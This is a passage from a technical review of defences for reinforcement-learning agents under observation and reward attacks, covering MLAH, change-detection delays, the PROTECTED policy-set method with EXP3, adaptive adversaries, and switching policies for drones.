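1. The developer may first train the nominal sub-policy alone, without attacks.
2. In use, the agent computes the pair of advantages at each step, and the master either keeps the current sub-policy or switches to the other.
3. After a batch of steps, the nominal sub-policy trains on the steps it controlled, and the adversarial sub-policy trains on the steps that it controlled.
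4. The master trains on all the steps, with the advantage pairs as its input, and the next batch begins.

The defender can't train the adversarial sub-policy beforehand because it has neither examples of the attack nor a way to simulate it. The sub-policy therefore starts from random weights and learns during the attack.

Nobody labels the steps as normal or attacked, so how well the training data are sorted depends on the master's choices, and the master needs accurate value estimates to choose well. Havens and colleagues compare the process to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between guessing which group each data point belongs to and fitting a model to each group. Better sorting improves the value estimates, which improves the sorting, but errors in either can also make the other worse. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of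 Unknown Adversaries* (2018) remarked that the argument for using advantages applies mostly once the value estimates are good, not early in learning.

### Why two policies should learn better than one

A single policy that trains through attacks learns from a mixture of true and false observations. Its value estimates for normal conditions come out too low, and Havens and colleagues call the shortfall *bias*. To calculate it, they model the attack as a chain with two conditions, normal and attacked. After a normal step, the next step is normal with probability $m$ and attacked with probability $1-m$. After an attacked step, the next is normal with probability $n$ and attacked with probability $1-n$. In the long run, the share of attacked steps is

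$$p_1=\frac{1-m}{1-m+n}$$

Let $V_0$ be the expected return if the agent only ever meets normal conditions, and $V_1$ the expected return if it is always under attack. A single policy averages the two according to their long-run shares, so its bias is

$$\delta_{\text{one}}=\frac{(1-m)(V_0-V_1)}{1-m+n}$$

With two sub-policies, the nominal one learns from normal steps, and an attack affects its estimate only through the chance that the next step is attacked:

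$$\delta_{\text{two}}=(1-m)(V_0-V_1)$$

With $m=0.9$, $n=0.3$, $V_0=100$ and $V_1=20$, the attack is on for $0.1/0.4$, or a quarter, of the time. The single policy's bias is $0.25\times 80=20$, so its value estimate for normal conditions is 80. With two sub-policies, the bias is $0.1\times 80=8$, and the nominal sub-policy's estimate is 92.

This result assumes that the master recognises the condition correctly and immediately. In the example, an attack lasts 3.3 steps on average. If the master needed five steps of poor rewards to detect an attack, about 83 per cent of attacks would end before it switched. The formulas also describe only the estimate for normal conditions, so they don't show how well the agent performs during an attack.

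Two policies have a smaller bias than one whenever $n<m$, which means that a normal step is more likely after a normal step than after an attacked one. If the attacker tossed a coin at every step, $m$ and $n$ would be equal and the second policy would bring no gain. Havens and colleagues mistakenly describe the condition as meaning that normal steps outnumber attacked ones in the long run. It also holds when $m=0.995$ and $n=0.005$, where the attack is on half the time.

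Havens and colleagues also prove that, under the further condition that the attack does enough damage, using two policies raises a lower bound on the expected return after each training update. A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee a higher return, and a referee complained that the paper barely interpreted the result.

### Results with a perfect master and with a learned one

Havens and colleagues compared MLAH with a single agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm they also used for every part of MLAH. Most of the attacks added random noise to the observations at every step of an attack period. The noise averaged zero in some attacks and was biased in one direction in others. This was a switching attacker, typically on for 5,000 steps and off for 10,000.

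In the main comparison, the master was an oracle that received the attack's status, on or off, at each step, so it did not have to detect anything. The task was the inverted pendulum, a simulated version of cart-pole. The table gives returns as a fraction of the best return without attack. The average attack lengths follow from the values of $n$ that Havens and colleagues list.

| Average attack length | PPO, training with attacks | Oracle MLAH, training with attacks | PPO, tested without attack | Oracle MLAH, tested without attack |
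|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 steps | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 20 steps | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 5 steps | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The most impressive results are in the last column, but they were measured with the attack switched off. They show that a separate auxiliary policy kept the attack from spoiling the primary policy's training, which is useful. In the attacked training runs, the benefit was large only for the longest attacks, where the MLAH figure had an uncertainty of ±0.24.

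The table also shows a result that the theory doesn't explain. In every attacked row $m$ and $n$ add up to 1, so the attack is on half the time and only the length of the periods varies. The formula therefore predicts the same bias for the single policy in all four rows, but PPO's training return tripled as the periods shortened. Havens and colleagues suggest that when the attack switches on and off rapidly, a single policy can treat the two conditions as one.

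On Hopper, oracle MLAH did better than PPO in normal conditions but worse during the attack. Its adversarial sub-policy coped with the noise less well than a single policy trained on both conditions. Poor detection can't be the reason, since the master was an oracle. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not always soften an attack as well as a single policy does.

There is less evidence for the learned master. On the pendulum, the master started with two random sub-policies and learned to use one during attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions, but this result does not show what return the agent earned. A referee asked for learning curves of the complete system alongside those of the oracle version, and pointed out that the paper did not give the number of training runs or the exact size of the perturbations.

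The same referee called the noise attacks crude and asked whether the adversarial sub-policy could learn to correct a false reading or only to ignore its input. The published version adds an experiment, absent from the July 2018 preprint, that partly answers the question. On an 11-by-11 grid, the attacker mirrored the agent's reported column, so an agent left of centre appeared to be on the right. After about 40,000 actions of normal training, attacks began in intervals of 5,000 actions. MLAH, with a learned master, needed about 50,000 more actions to learn both when to switch and how to move under the attack. A mirror attack is a favourable case because it destroys no information and a policy can undo it exactly. The published version also mentions one example of a gradient-based attack in its supplement.

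### Long and short attack periods

*Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, used a learned master throughout. Its agent moved on a 21-by-21 grid, earning 100 points for reaching the centre and losing one per step. The researchers trained one sub-policy for 40 rounds without attacks, then attacked periodically for 450 more rounds of up to 1,000 steps. The attacks mirrored the agent's coordinates or shifted them by more than half the width of the grid.

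With attack intervals of 10,000 steps, the single-policy agent's rewards fell sharply during attacks, while MLAH's mostly stayed at their normal level. In the stable runs, the adversarial sub-policy had learned to do the reverse of what the false position suggested. At times, however, the master chose the wrong sub-policy, and rewards collapsed until there had been enough bad outcomes to correct its choice.

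Lee and colleagues then shortened the interval in stages, down to 2 steps. Long intervals gave better rewards, with a median above 150 per round, but also more of these collapses. Below about 250 steps, the collapses became rarer, while typical rewards fell and varied more. They explain that the master can no longer distinguish the two conditions, so both sub-policies learn the same mixed task. The damage was modest, but they note that an extra step lowers the reward only slightly on this grid. In a task where one wrong action has severe consequences, the same confusion would do more harm.

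In one run the master chose what the researchers had defined as the wrong sub-policy for much of the first 300 rounds, yet rewards stayed close to normal. The sub-policies had swapped roles and retrained. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that MLAH could follow an attacker who changes method, though they did not test this. They add that several attacks in quick succession, which they also did not test, might require a third sub-policy.

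### The delay before the switch

Havens and colleagues describe MLAH as agnostic to the attack model. This is fair with respect to the form and size of the false readings, which the algorithm doesn't use, but MLAH does make assumptions about timing. The agent has to collect lower-than-expected rewards before the master can react, and the attack has to last long enough for the adversarial sub-policy to learn from it. Havens and colleagues concede both points in a single sentence of the published version, although a referee had thought the delay deserved more discussion, especially for tasks with sparse rewards, where the effect of a bad action may not show until much later.

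Statisticians have studied this kind of delay for decades under the name of quickest change detection. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, apply it to reinforcement learning. If the behaviour of the environment before and after the change is known, the best achievable delay is roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log F}{I}$$

where $F$ is the average time between false alarms and $I$ is the average amount of information that each step gives about the change. With $F$ at 10,000 steps and $I$ at 0.5, the delay is about 18 steps. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 9 steps. But if the attack is subtle and $I$ drops to 0.01, the delay grows to about 920 steps. $I$ also depends on the agent's own actions, so the policy that earns the most may be slow to reveal a change.

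When no model of the environment is available, Chen and colleagues monitor only the rewards. They keep a running total of how far each reward falls below its usual average, minus an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose rewards normally average 1, the allowance is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 5. If an attack lowers the average reward to 0.7, the total grows by 0.2 per step and the alarm goes off after 25 steps. A lower threshold would detect the attack sooner but cause more false alarms. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change in the Transition Kernel* (2022) analyses the same trade-off for a system that switches between two controllers, and finds that the best threshold depends on the current state.

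Unlike the rewards in this example, real rewards vary over an episode and are correlated between neighbouring steps. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents, changed their environments and measured how quickly several tests detected the drop in reward. They allowed each test a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over 30 or 50 episodes. On a pendulum task, a test of the average reward did not detect the drop even when the penalty for using the motor tripled. Their own tests, which give less weight to the noisiest parts of an episode, detected every such increase, usually within a few episodes. Each episode has 200 steps, so even a good test may need hundreds of steps to detect a drop.

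Recent theory has the same weakness. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) calculates that MASTER, an earlier algorithm that infers a change from unexpectedly high regret, would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes before it could signal a change. The DARLING algorithm instead sets aside whole episodes for random actions and tests the resulting rewards and state changes directly. It outperformed competing algorithms in simulation, but its guarantee holds only if changes are far enough apart. Few operators would also let a deployed robot act at random for an entire episode. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) observes that methods for changing environments typically act only after the change has affected observed behaviour.

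MLAH did best in periods lasting thousands of steps, but effective attacks can be much shorter. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made agents fail by falsifying one observation per episode in a driving simulator, two in Pong and Breakout, and fewer than five in four simulated control tasks. Against attacks this short, MLAH would usually switch too late, and its adversarial sub-policy would have almost nothing to train on.

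### Where the reward comes from

In Havens and colleagues' definition of an attack, the attacker can alter observations but not rewards. That is natural in a simulator, but a deployed system often has to calculate its reward from its own sensors. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, assume this and point out that it exposes the reward to the same attacker. If a car uses a camera to measure its distance from the centre of the lane, it will receive the full reward whenever a false image shows it in the middle. There would then be no shortfall in reward to make MLAH switch policies.

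Even an honest reward doesn't make the advantage estimate fully trustworthy, because the value network still reads the false observations. Without discounting, and with equal weight on every step, the value estimates inside a window of $h$ steps cancel out, which leaves

$$A=r_t+\dots+r_{t+h-1}+V(\tilde{s}_{t+h})-V(\tilde{s}_t)$$

An attacker who controls the observations can influence the last two terms. The rewards outweigh these terms over a long window but may not over a short one, so a master that reacts quickly is easier to mislead. Havens and colleagues argue that it would be especially hard or infeasible for an attacker to stay hidden, because it would have to keep showing observations for which the agent expects equally bad rewards. They did not test such an attacker.

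An attacker can disrupt an agent's training by tampering only with the timing of rewards. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who controls the scheduling of a robot's software and can read its memory, but can't change any reward's value. Delaying or dropping rewards badly damaged the training of Q-learning agents on Pong and Breakout. The attacks remained nearly as effective when the agent checked that rewards arrived in the right order. MLAH uses a different training algorithm, but it also trains on rewards as they arrive, for as long as it is in use. Lee and colleagues left corrupted rewards to future work.

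An attacker who falsifies rewards can't always succeed with little tampering, however. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who wants a learning agent to adopt a particular policy, in environments whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. They test whether the attacker can make the target policy look strictly best without altering the rewards the agent receives for following it. If so, the agent soon stops trying anything else, and the total amount of tampering becomes negligible compared with the number of episodes. If not, the tampering must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no special protection. The attack that needs little tampering works on any learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Havens and colleagues prove no regret bound for MLAH,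 so the result doesn't settle how much tampering it would take to mislead the master.

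## Learning during deployment which policy to use

MLAH trains its auxiliary policy during an attack, so the agent performs badly until that policy has learned to handle the attack. A defender could instead train a set of policies beforehand, so that the agent only has to choose among them during deployment. Choosing among options with unknown payoffs is called a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Solving this problem usually takes far less data than training a neural network.

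Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, apply this idea to observation attacks. Their defence, PROTECTED, trains policies that complement each other, then adjusts how often the agent uses each one based on the returns it earns. They argue that agents trained only for the worst case give up too much return when attacks are weak or absent. They expect many real attacks to be weak because an attacker must first get past protected sensors and the strongest attack is hard to learn.

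### Building the policy set

The set should contain a good answer to every permitted attack, but it should also be small, because trying out each policy takes time. Liu and colleagues measure the quality of a set by its *optimality gap*. If $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ against attacker $\nu$, the gap of a set $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ is

$$\text{Gap}=\max_{\nu}\Big(\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\nu)-\max_{k}J(\pi_k,\nu)\Big)$$

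For each attacker, the bracket is the difference in return between the best possible policy and the best policy in the set. The gap is the largest of these differences. If the gap is 10, then for every attacker the set contains a policy whose return is within 10 points of the best possible against that attacker.

A new policy adds nothing to the set if it is *dominated*, meaning that some random mixture of the policies already in the set does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose policy A scores 100 under one attack and 20 under another, while policy B scores 20 and 100. A policy that scores 50 under both attacks is dominated, because choosing between A and B by coin toss averages 60 under each. A policy C that scores 70 under both is not dominated, although A beats it under one attack and B under the other. If the attacker picks one of the two attacks at random before each episode,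 C averages 70 while A and B average 60, so the set has a gap of at least 10 without C.

PROTECTED adds policies one at a time. Ideally, each new policy is the one that the existing set covers least:

$$\pi_{k+1}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\omega}\;\max_{\nu}\Big(J(\pi,\nu)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}[J(\pi',\nu)]\Big)$$

Here $\omega$ is a mixture of the policies found so far. Nobody can solve this exactly for neural networks, so Liu and colleagues use an approximate procedure.

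1. Train a first policy.
2. Start a new policy as a copy of the latest one, and create a simulated attacker.
3. Find the existing policy that does best against this attacker.
4. Adjust the attacker to widen the new policy's lead over that existing policy.
5. Adjust the new policy to earn more against the attacker.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds, add the new policy to the set, and return to step 2.

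This attacker looks for false readings under which the new policy does better than every existing one, unlike the attacker in ordinary adversarial training. These readings identify situations that no policy already in the set handles well.

Liu and colleagues prove that the exact procedure reaches any desired gap after a finite number of additions. The proof doesn't extend to the approximate version, because gradient training may miss both the best new policy and the most revealing attacker.

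In their experiments, Liu and colleagues simulate attackers with PA-AD, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and which they call the strongest method available at the time. PROTECTED is therefore attack-aware, because its policies are trained against one kind of attacker, although the later choice among them uses no information about the attack.

### Choosing a policy with EXP3

During deployment, PROTECTED chooses a policy at the start of each episode using EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may control.

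1. Give every policy the same probability.
2. Draw a policy at random according to the current probabilities.
3. Run it for the whole episode and record its return $R$.
4. Credit that policy with $R/p$, where $p$ was its probability of being drawn. The others receive nothing for this episode.
5. Make each policy's new probability proportional to $e^{\eta C}$, where $C$ is its total credit so far and $\eta$ controls how fast the probabilities change. Return to step 2.

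Dividing by $p$ corrects for how rarely some policies run. If a policy runs with probability 0.1 and gets a return of 50, it receives a credit of 500 when it runs and 0 otherwise, so its average credit is 50 per episode. The agent only has to update one number per policy, and no network needs further training.

The usual measure of success for such an algorithm is *regret*, the return lost by comparison with the best single policy in hindsight. With $t$ now counting episodes, $\nu_t$ the attacker in episode $t$ and $\pi_t$ the policy used,

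$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu_t)-J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\big]$$

If an agent earns 60 per episode over 100 episodes and the best single policy would have earned 75, the regret is 1,500, or 15 per episode. When the comparison covers every possible policy and not just the set, Liu and colleagues show that EXP3's expected regret satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]}{T}\le 2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}+\text{Gap}$$

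where $K$ is the number of policies and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so $H$ is also the highest possible return. The first term is the cost of finding the right policy in the set, and the second is the cost of not having a better one.

With 5 policies and 800 episodes, $K\ln K$ is about 8.05 and the first term is $2H\sqrt{8.05/800}\approx 0.20H$. The guarantee therefore allows an average shortfall of about 20 per cent of the maximum return, plus the gap. Reducing the first term to 5 per cent takes about 12,800 episodes. Over 800 episodes, the first term is about 13 per cent with three policies and 26 per cent with seven, so extra policies have to reduce the gap enough to offset the slower search. These figures are worst-case limits, and EXP3 can learn much faster in practice.

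The bound also assumes that the recorded returns are correct, so false rewards can mislead EXP3 just as they can mislead MLAH's master.

### Attacks that defeat every efficient learner

The guarantee is useful only when the set is small and its gap is low. Liu and colleagues prove two results that limit how often a defender can have both.

When a defender compares itself with all possible policies, any algorithm that keeps regret low against every sequence of attackers needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length. The proof uses a task that works like a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps, the agent picks one of two actions. One wrong action sends it permanently to a bad state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it is still in the good state at the end. The attacker replaces every observation with the same meaningless one.

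The agent then learns nothing along the way and has to find the right sequence of actions by trial and error. There are $2^H$ sequences of $H$ steps, about a million for 20 steps and about $10^{15}$ for 50. The problem is this hard even though the attacker in this example is static and doesn't react to the defender. The result holds even if the attacker can replace each state with only one other.

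Liu and colleagues point out that the exchanged states in their example have very different rewards and transitions. The result may therefore not apply when the attacker can make only small changes and nearby states behave alike, as they often do in robot control, and the paper leaves this case open.

The other result is that, in a task with only two states and two actions, any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies has a gap of at least 1/4. The state at each step is random, and the right action depends on it. The attacker's plan determines whether each step's report gives the true state or the opposite one. A policy that accepts the true reports and reverses the false ones always takes the right action, but each of the $2^H$ plans requires a different policy.

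The proven gap of 1/4 is a quarter of one step's reward, which is little in a long episode, but a very small set can lose much more. For example, a set might contain only two policies, one that always trusts the reading and one that always assumes the opposite. In a ten-step episode, an attacker who lies on five steps limits both to 5 points out of 10, while a policy suited to that plan would score 10. Whether sets of a practical size work well therefore depends on the task, and only experiments can determine this.

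### Tests on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested PROTECTED with five policies on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They compared it with three existing methods that train a single policy for the worst case. Besides PA-AD, the attacks were random noise, an attack based on an estimated value function, and SA-RL, an earlier method that also trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over 50 episodes, with the best of the three single-policy methods in brackets.

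| Robot | No attack | SA-RL attack | PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 ± 108 (3,616 ± 99) | 2,526 ± 682 (2,390 ± 145) | 2,896 ± 723 (2,579 ± 229) |
| Walker2d | 6,319 ± 31 (4,178 ± 529) | 6,085 ± 620 (3,770 ± 196) | 5,803 ± 857 (2,722 ± 173) |
| HalfCheetah | 7,095 ± 88 (6,289 ± 342) | 5,089 ± 86 (5,365 ± 54) | 4,411 ± 718 (4,269 ± 172) |
| Ant | 5,769 ± 290 (5,596 ± 225) | 4,524 ± 79 (3,822 ± 185) | 4,312 ± 281 (3,164 ± 163) |

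PROTECTED had the highest average in 19 of the 20 comparisons, counting those for the two attacks that the table omits. The exception was HalfCheetah under SA-RL, where WocaR, the strongest of the three older methods, did better. PROTECTED's gains on Walker2d and Ant under attack are large, but its lead on HalfCheetah under PA-AD is small enough to be due to chance.

An average can also hide bad episodes. On Hopper under PA-AD, PROTECTED earns more than WocaR on average, but its returns vary more. One standard deviation below the average is 2,173 for PROTECTED and 2,350 for WocaR, so PROTECTED's poor episodes may well be worse.

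On Walker2d, PROTECTED is about 2,100 points ahead even with no attack, so part of its advantage comes from better walking. Liu and colleagues also put the three older agents into one set and let EXP3 choose among them. Under PA-AD, this set scored 3,158 on Walker2d and 3,246 on Ant, only somewhat more than WocaR alone and far less than PROTECTED. Most of the gain therefore came from the way PROTECTED builds its set rather than from choosing among policies.

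Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to defend against weaker attacks and were surprised to see gains against the strongest one. They suspect that older methods often get stuck on a mediocre policy, while PROTECTED requires each new policy to differ from the earlier ones. Results from 21 training runs per method fit this explanation. WocaR's best run scored higher than PROTECTED's on both Hopper (3,284 against 3,057) and HalfCheetah (4,579 against 4,533), but its median run scored lower on both.

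The same comparison appears to contain a copying error. It lists PROTECTED's median on Walker2d as 4,239 ± 295, which is identical to WocaR's best run, and Ant has a similar match. The main figure of 5,803 also appears in the tests of set size, so it is probably correct.

**Attack strength.** The agents also faced random noise well above the usual attack budget. As the noise grew, PROTECTED's returns fell more slowly than those of two of the older methods, except on Hopper, where all three ended up with nearly equal returns. This is some evidence that PROTECTED helps against attack budgets the defender did not foresee, though random noise is a mild attack.

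Under PA-AD, a set of three policies beat the older methods on every robot. Increasing the set to seven raised the average from 2,675 to 2,910 on Hopper and from 5,783 to 5,930 on Walker2d, and by about 1 per cent on HalfCheetah and Ant. These gains are all smaller than the standard deviations, so the theory's exponential requirement on set size does not seem to matter much on these tasks.

Liu and colleagues trained the first policy for 5 million steps on Ant and 2.5 million on the other robots. They started each later policy from the one before and trained it for half as many steps, so five policies took three times as many steps as one. They report a total running time about twice that of the older methods.

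EXP3 found the best policy within 800 episodes, which is up to 800,000 steps of operation if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) tested the method independently and found that it usually converged faster. With only ten episodes to adapt, the agents on Ant and Hopper became robust, but the one on Walker2d did not. PROTECTED's largest gain was on Walker2d, so that gain may also take the longest to appear in deployment.

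*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* also objects that self-driving cars and industrial controllers have no margin for error within one episode, let alone over several. This is a serious objection for any task in which a single failure can do great harm. PROTECTED suits tasks that the agent repeats many times and in which failures during learning are tolerable.

### Attackers that switch on and off

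The tests described so far used static attackers. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers on Ant that alternated between PA-AD and no attack. In one version, the attacker switched after a fixed period of between 100 and 1,000 episodes. In the other, it switched with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 every 50 episodes. PROTECTED earned a higher average return than two single-policy methods in every version, and its probabilities of choosing each policy shifted as the attack started and stopped.

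These results go beyond what the regret bound guarantees. Ordinary regret compares the agent with a single policy used throughout, which is a weak standard when the attack changes. Suppose the set contains only policies A and B from the earlier example, and the attacker alternates between the two attacks every 1,000 episodes. Either policy used throughout averages 60, so an agent that also averages 60 has no regret, although switching policies whenever the attack changes would average 100.

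EXP3 can also be slow to switch policies when the attack changes, because it adds up credit from the first episode. After 1,000 episodes of the first attack, A's expected credit is 80,000 points ahead of B's, and B needs another 1,000 episodes of the second attack to catch up. A variant called EXP3.S has a performance guarantee relative to the best sequence of policies with a limited number of switches, but PROTECTED uses plain EXP3.

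The switching attackers were also fairly easy to follow because they used one attack method, kept it fixed during an episode, and switched regardless of what the defender was doing.

### An attacker who knows the policy set

Liu and colleagues also consider how to attack a defender who can choose among several policies. An attack that ruins one policy is of little use if the defender can move to another. They assume an attacker who knows the whole set and expects the defender to find the best answer, and they give this attacker the objective

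$$\min_{\nu}\;\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big]$$

where $\omega$ is any mixture of policies in the set. Suppose one attack reduces the first policy to 10 but leaves the second at 90, while another attack reduces both to 50. The first attack does more harm to an agent that has only the first policy. Against an agent with both policies, the second attack is better for the attacker, because the defender can never do better than 50.

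The objective is a sensible test of the policy set, but it is unclear whether Liu and colleagues used it in their experiments. According to their appendix, they trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers for 10 million steps on Ant and 5 million on the other robots, varied the attackers' training settings for each defence, and reported the strongest of 108 attackers. The appendix does not include the objective for attacking a whole set, so the PA-AD scores could come from attackers trained against either the complete set or a single policy. Using attackers trained against a single policy would make the defence look stronger than it is.

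Even an attacker trained on this objective does not try to mislead EXP3 while EXP3 is still learning. It finds a single fixed attack, on the assumption that EXP3 has already settled on the best policy.

### When the attacker reacts to the defender's choices

An attacker who watches the agent can choose each attack based on the policies the agent has used so far. EXP3's regret bound still holds in this case, but low regret no longer means that the agent has done well. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) explains why.

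Let $R_t(k_1,\dots,k_t)$ be the return in episode $t$, which may now depend on every policy choice up to that point. Ordinary regret keeps the real history and changes only the current choice:

$$\max_{k}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R_t(k_1,\dots,k_{t-1},k)-R_t(k_1,\dots,k_t)\big]$$

This describes a situation that could never occur. The attacker reacts to the policies the defender really used, while the defender somehow collects the returns of another policy in secret. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead, which lets the attacker react to the alternative as well:

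$$\max_{k}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t(k,\dots,k)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t(k_1,\dots,k_t)$$

For example, suppose the attacker strikes in an episode if and only if the agent used policy B in the previous one. A strike reduces any policy's return from 1 to 0. An agent that always uses B earns 1 in the first episode and 0 in every later one. Its ordinary regret is zero, because every other policy would also have earned 0 in the attacked episodes. But if the agent had always used policy A, the attacker would never have struck, and the agent would have earned 1 every time. Its policy regret over 1,000 episodes is 999.

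*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. If the attacker ignores the defender's choices, ordinary regret and policy regret are the same.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every attacker. The attacker in their proof picks one policy that the agent might use in the first episode. If the agent uses it then, the attacker ruins every later episode. Otherwise, the attacker does nothing. An agent that starts by choosing at random among five policies has a one in five chance of losing all return after the first episode, so on average it loses about a fifth of the maximum return, however long it keeps learning.

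EXP3's probabilities of choosing each policy depend only on past choices and results, so an attacker who knows both can calculate them. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker who makes each policy's loss equal to its current probability. If two policies have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they lose 0.9 and 0.1 of the maximum return. EXP3 then shifts towards the second policy, whose losses rise with its probability, until both probabilities settle at one half and the agent keeps losing half the maximum return. If the agent had kept to one policy, that policy's losses would have lowered the probability the attacker calculated for it, and the attacks on it would have weakened.

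This example does not prove that PROTECTED would fail on a robot, because an attacker with a small observation budget may not be able to impose any loss it likes on each policy. But it shows that EXP3's regret bound offers no protection against the kind of attacker it describes. Liu and colleagues did not test PROTECTED against this kind of attacker.

Attackers with a limited memory are easier to handle. If the attacker responds only to the last $m$ episodes, the defender can keep the same policy for a batch of episodes and give EXP3 the average return of the whole batch. The attacker's reaction to the previous policy then affects only the first $m$ episodes in the batch. Arora and colleagues show that policy regret grows no faster than

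$$(m+1)\,(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus smaller terms, measured in units of the maximum return. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With five policies and an attacker who remembers one episode, the bound reaches 20 per cent after about 56,000 episodes, with batches of ten. The ordinary bound for the same set reached that level after 800. Batches also force the agent to keep using a failing policy until the batch ends.

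### Forgetting old evidence

A selector can follow a changing attack by gradually reducing the weight of older results, as well as by detecting sudden changes. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) uses gradual forgetting to protect drones that have to reach a target without hitting moving obstacles. The agent observes the relative positions of the target and the nearest obstacle, along with the obstacle's velocity, and sets the parameters of a path planner.

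The policy set contains one ordinary policy and four trained alongside an adversary that controlled 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of each action. Panda and Guo then use these policies against false observations, even though the adversary in training interfered with actions.

The selector uses *discounted Thompson sampling*. For each policy $k$, it keeps counts of successes $S_k$ and failures $F_k$.

1. For each policy, draw a plausible success rate at random from a beta distribution based on $S_k$ and $F_k$. The more evidence there is, the closer the draw tends to be to the observed rate.
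2. Use the policy with the highest draw, and record a success or a failure.
3. Multiply all the counts by 0.8, then add the new result to the counts of the policy used.

With a discount of 0.8, a result from ten steps ago counts for only 11 per cent as much as a new one, and the total evidence about all the policies together can never exceed the equivalent of five trials. If a policy has four successes and one failure and then goes unused for ten steps, its counts fall to 0.43 and 0.11. The ratio is the same, but with so little evidence the draws vary widely, and the selector eventually tries the policy again. However, five trials are too few to reliably distinguish a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

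### Where the drone's successes come from

In this scheme a success is not a safe flight. Panda and Guo start from the values that an ordinary policy's critic, its learned value network, gives to true observations. They then measure how far each policy's values under attack differ from these. If that distance is $d_k$ for policy $k$, the chance of a success is proportional to

$$\frac{d_{\min}}{d_k}$$

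where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance for any policy. With distances of 2, 4 and 8, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The selector thus learns to prefer the policy whose values the attack disturbs least.

Calculating these distances requires both the true observation and the false one. A simulator has both, but a drone under attack has only the false one, so Panda and Guo calculate the success probabilities in advance, using a gradient attack with full access to the network. The selector trains for 800 steps at each attack strength from 0.5 to 2.5, in increments of 0.5. Their algorithm never uses a reward from an actual flight, and they don't explain how a drone could get the feedback it needs to keep learning in the air. The selector is therefore attack-aware, and most of its learning takes place before deployment.

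The drone trained with one moving obstacle and was tested with four. Under a stronger gradient attack with 50 optimisation steps, Panda and Guo report an average reward about 50 per cent higher than that of the other methods. The drone avoided conflicts, keeping its distance from every obstacle, in about 5 per cent more flights than with adversarial training and about 10 per cent more than with a method that trains for random takeovers of the controls. The number of conflicts varied less with adversarial training.

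In a second test, the attack falsified the drone's position by 0.04 to 0.06 units at every step, on a route about 13 units long. The drone that switched policies stayed close to the best path, while drones using the other methods overcorrected. The selector had not trained on this attack, so the result is some evidence that switching can protect against an unforeseen attack. However, both attacks were static, and neither was designed to account for the selector.

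It is also unclear how much the switching contributed, because Panda and Guo don't compare the selector with the policy trained with 30 per cent adversarial control used alone. That policy had the highest success probability at almost every attack strength, although the 20 per cent policy did better at a strength of 1.0. They also tried other selectors, including Thompson sampling without a discount, and found no significant difference in reward, but the discounted version produced more flights without conflicts at high attack strengths.

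### The regret claim for discounted sampling

Panda and Guo state that their selector's regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KMT\log T}$$

for $K$ policies and $M$ changes in the attack. If this held, the average loss per step would shrink towards zero as long as changes were rare. They take the bound from Wu, Iyer and Wang (2018), in *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment*, but that work analyses a different algorithm. It monitors the prediction errors of several models and discards a model when its errors become too frequent. Wu and colleagues neither use discounted Thompson sampling nor prove anything about it.

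The accompanying proof also has problems. It concludes that the probability of the selector picking the best policy approaches 1 during any long period without changes. But its upper bound on the probability of a wrong choice depends on the discount and the difference between the policies, not on how much time has passed. With a discount of 0.8, the selector always uses about five trials' worth of evidence, so it will keep making mistakes.

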